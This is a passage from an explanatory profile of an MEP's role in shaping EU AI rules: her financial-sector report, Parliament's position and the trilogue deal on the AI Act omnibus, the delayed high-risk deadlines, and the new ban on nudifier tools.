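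She also wanted to abolish the planned public register of high-risk systems and to start penalties after 24 months instead of 12. Neither change made it into the law. Amendment 791, which later mattered most, would have exempted any system already covered by sector-specific rules from the specific high-risk requirements. It also failed, but she was in a much stronger position when the question came up again.

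### The report on AI in finance

Her first AI file as rapporteur was an own-initiative report for the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, where she is a substitute. When she presented her draft on 4 September 2025, MEPs had tabled about 174 amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs discuss deployment of artificial intelligence in EU financial sector*.

The AI Act treats two financial uses of AI as high-risk: judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Banks and insurers must also follow older laws on risk management, data and outsourcing. In its final resolution, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission for practical guidance on how those laws apply to AI. It also asked the Commission to remove duplicate requirements and consider whether finance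 needs its own "sandboxes", where firms can test AI under a regulator's supervision.

MEPs considered existing financial law "mainly sufficient" for current uses of AI and warned that more legislation would add complexity. Kokalari said more bluntly in the EPP Group's *Clearer, not more rules for AI in finance* (2025) that Parliament wanted simpler, clearer rules and "not new legislation for AI in finance". Her main argument was competitiveness. In her speech before the vote, reproduced on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts, she said the United States and China were ahead in AI and that Europe's prosperity was at stake. The resolution gives some support for this, citing €33 billion in venture funding for European developers of foundation models between 2018 and 2023, against more than €120 billion for American ones.

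But the resolution is more cautious than her summary. MEPs warned of discrimination, false answers from language models and dependence on a few technology suppliers. They called for human oversight of fully autonomous systems and wanted supervisors to keep looking for gaps in the law.

That balance probably helped her win votes on the left. Parliament adopted the resolution on 25 November 2025 by 426 votes to 182, with 39 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* shows 116 Socialists in favour and three against. Renew voted for it unanimously, and most of the conservative ECR group also supported it. No member of the Greens, The Left or the far-right Patriots for Europe voted in favour.

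Through Parliament's AI Act Working Group, Kokalari also follows how the AI Act works in practice, according to a speaker biography from Women in Tech Sweden. The group can question the Commission and gather evidence but cannot change the law.

### What Parliament changed in the AI omnibus

By late 2025, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were less than a year from taking effect, but companies still lacked much of what they needed to comply. The technical standards that turn broad duties into concrete tests were late, and many of the national authorities and bodies responsible for checking systems were also behind schedule.

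The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. It planned to start the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. This would have given companies more time, but they would not have known exactly how much.

Kokalari and McNamara drafted Parliament's response. The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted it on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* records. The full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

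| Issue | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When support is ready, with latest possible dates | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in products | Same as Parliament's position |
| AI in products under EU safety laws | No general exemption | Lighter AI Act duties across 12 product laws | Exemption for machinery only |
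| "Nudifier" tools | No new ban | Ban | Ban, which also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material |
| Machine-readable marking by content generators already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Teaching staff about AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Where necessary | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary |

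The Council had adopted its own position on 13 March, five days before the committee vote. Like Parliament, it wanted fixed deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Parliament's committee report of 19 March 2026 had stricter wording on staff training and sensitive data than the Commission's. But Parliament wanted to relax the rules on products much further than the Commission did. After the committee vote, Kokalari said that Europe should make AI easier to use, "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

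### The dispute over products

An annex to the AI Act sorts product laws into two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, companies must follow both the product's own safety law and the AI Act's high-risk rules. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the high-risk rules do not apply directly, and the EU has to write AI requirements into the product law instead.

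Parliament wanted to treat all 12 laws in Section A like those in Section B. This could spare manufacturers of products such as medical devices, who already have to prove that their products are safe, from documenting the same risk twice. However, the older laws may not cover problems specific to AI, such as biased training data, and updating them one by one could take years.

McNamara also had doubts, even though he was negotiating for Parliament. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that he accepted overlapping rules could be hard to manage, but warned that moving AI rules into sector laws might be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

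The second trilogue, on 28 April, broke down after 12 hours. The negotiators had agreed on the new dates but not on AI in products, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) adds that they disagreed about the details of the nudifier ban, and that Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise. Both sides were under pressure because, without a new law, the original high-risk rules would take effect on 2 August.

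Parliament and the Council reached a deal early on 7 May, after another nine hours. Only machinery moved to Section B. In Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Kokalari said Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws and the Council had accepted just one. She called it "a major battle". She rejected the suggestion that the exemption was a favour to Germany, which had pressed for it, and said many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

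The Commission can still add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and has until 2 August 2028 to do so. For the other 11 laws, it can lift particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equivalent protection. Kokalari therefore got one exemption, for machinery, and a procedure that could lead to more relief, which is much less than her mandate set out.

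### From the deal to the law

The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament followed on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March but only 12 more against.

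In the debate, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". This fits the high-risk duties but not the whole law. The earlier bans and the rules for general-purpose models stayed in force, and most of the remaining provisions took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. McNamara stressed that the omnibus preserved the act's structure.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment, social affairs and health ministers, as the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records. Ministers in any policy area can formally approve a text that governments have already agreed on. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

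### What the new dates mean for a hiring tool

Software that ranks job applications is a stand-alone high-risk system. Under the original law, a company selling it and a supermarket chain using it to choose whom to interview would have had to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. Böcker and Strehlau (2026), in *Digital Regulation*, list recruitment systems among those whose duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later.

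The seller has those 16 months to finish its risk assessment, test its data for bias and prepare its documentation, ideally with completed standards to work from. The delay leaves applicants with less protection, because until December 2027 the AI Act does not require the seller to do any of this, or the supermarket to tell them that it is using a high-risk system. Applicants still have rights under data protection and discrimination law, but it is hard to prove discrimination by software if nobody has to document how it works.

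The delay will probably also leave more high-risk systems outside the rules even after the duties begin. The AI Act generally covers systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly.

The delay is shorter for AI in products. The high-risk duties for a system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger, for example, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system that only predicts which floors will be busy for a lift will not automatically be high-risk, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone.

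Two smaller changes fit with Kokalari's earlier work. Some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have grown too large to count as medium-sized. This goes further than the small-firm exemption she defended in the DSA. National authorities also keep their powers over AI in financial institutions, although the Commission's AI Office gains more control over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. In her finance report, Parliament had supported leaving high-risk AI in the financial sector to financial supervisors.

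She was less successful on the public register, which she had tried unsuccessfully to abolish in 2022. The Commission had proposed ending providers' duty to register systems that are on the high-risk list but that they consider exempt. The May deal restored that duty.

### The ban on "nudifier" tools

The new ban was the omnibus's main addition to the AI Act. It followed a scandal in late 2025 over the use of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The ban covers images, video and audio, and applies from 2 December 2026.

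Companies may not sell or release a system intended to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. A general image generator is also illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the law if they use any AI system to make such material, even if the system is otherwise legal.

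The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the safeguards a company must have. Possible safeguards include removing harmful material from training data, training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, and the company must respond when users find ways around them. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish images, or medical and clothing try-on tools used with the person's consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception for legitimate testing of whether a system complies with it.

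Kokalari supported the ban and mentioned it in her June speech, but it was a joint achievement. McNamara emphasized it more in his public statements, and the Council also wanted a ban.

### Too weak or too timid?

In mid-April, more than 40 organisations wrote to Parliament saying that the planned changes would weaken the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights. According to The Next Web, they were particularly worried about biometric identification, AI in schools and medical AI.

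The final law addresses only part of this complaint. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Parliament did not get the exemption it had sought for them. But the duties for high-risk biometric and educational systems start 16 months later than planned, and people affected by those systems in the meantime get nothing in return. The critics are right about that, even if the delay is temporary and the missing standards would have made the original date hard to enforce.

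Kokalari's argument about products is stronger than her argument about stand-alone systems. A lift or a toy has to pass safety checks even without the AI Act. Usually no comparable product law covers a program that ranks job applicants or grades exams, so her case for delay for these systems depends on the standards being late and on companies' need for clarity.

Some business lawyers had the opposite complaint. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement how the EU AI Act changes* said that the original proposals made "only modest simplifications" and that the trilogues had watered them down, although it welcomed the delay and the changes for machinery. Kokalari largely agreed about the trilogues and blamed the Council for being less ambitious than Parliament about cutting red tape and overlap.

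By autumn the debate had shifted to enforcement. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German EPP member, criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. The incidents mainly concern the general-purpose model rules, which the omnibus had not delayed.
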